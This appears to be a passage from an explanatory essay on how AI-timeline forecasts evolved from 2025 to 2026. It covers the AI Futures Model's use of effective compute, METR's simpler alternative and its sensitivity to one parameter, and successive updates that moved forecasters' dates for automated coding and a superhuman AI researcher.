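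By then Lifland had revised the model and moved the median for benchmarks and gaps to 2030. The biggest change, a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, added eight months.

### From a list of gaps to one quantity

The same group's next model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), in effect replaced the list of separate barriers with a single cause, effective compute, whose main result is coding ability. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The forecasters estimate how much of it would fully automate coding by extending the trend in the length of tasks AI can do.

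They still track a second ability, research taste, which means choosing good experiments and learning from the results. They also specify a correlation between how fast coding and research taste improve, so an early date for one milestone is evidence of a short wait for the next. In 17% of all simulations, the later acceleration is at least as strong as in the *AI 2027* model, with each doubling of research speed taking no more than about 70% as long as the last. That share rises to 35% among simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027.

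The new model nevertheless gave a later date. With Lifland's median settings, the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the simpler of the two *AI 2027* models to December 2031. About two of those five years came from expecting less help from AI before coding is fully automated, and about one came from counting compute for experiments as an input that coding labour can't fully replace. Adding this complement therefore pushed the date back, as would be expected if all the barriers have to fall.

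Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, allowed for substitution in his own estimate of the dates. He thought current methods were most likely to fall short in continual learning and learning from little data, but wasn't sure that automating AI research required either ability. A company could perhaps make up for lacking them by pooling the experience of all its deployed agents, giving the agents very large stores of files and updating their weights often.

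When a forecast combines all the barriers into one quantity, a single assumption can move the whole forecast. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the parameter for whether longer tasks get progressively easier could shift the AI Futures model's date for full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model. A model with fewer parameters is easier to check, but its builders still have to decide how far progress on short tasks carries over to long ones.

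AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) again moved the dates earlier, shifting Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, largely because AI agents had improved at long coding tasks faster than expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other methods of estimating the date, one that extends the trend in how much AI speeds up engineers and one that uses the growth of AI companies' revenue. The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident.

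Agreement among the three methods is stronger evidence if they can fail separately. All three feed into the same model of effective compute, and the same people chose the parameters. The AI Futures Project said it might have leaned subconsciously towards its existing views, although it tried not to look at the results before choosing. If one mistaken assumption could throw off all three methods, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent estimates.

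The forecasters brought some separate barriers back in by adjusting their results. Brendan Halstead suspected that models' judgment and alignment might be complements to their narrow technical skill. If judgment and alignment improve more slowly, the speed-up from AI would level off once they became the limit. He also allowed for unknown research steps that can't overlap. In a quarter of his simulations, he set a minimum of six months between automated coding and AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for data shortages.

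Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then all changed their forecasts because of one new piece of evidence, METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic. They announced in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows things down. They mean an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of such an AI before 2029 at only 50%.

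A measurement of how fast one company is improving had such a large effect on this forecast because the forecasters treat nearly all the skills that models still lack as results of the same process. It couldn't have had that effect in a forecast with independent barriers, where it would be weak evidence about those skills. If the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range, the forecasters' dates are probably all too early.
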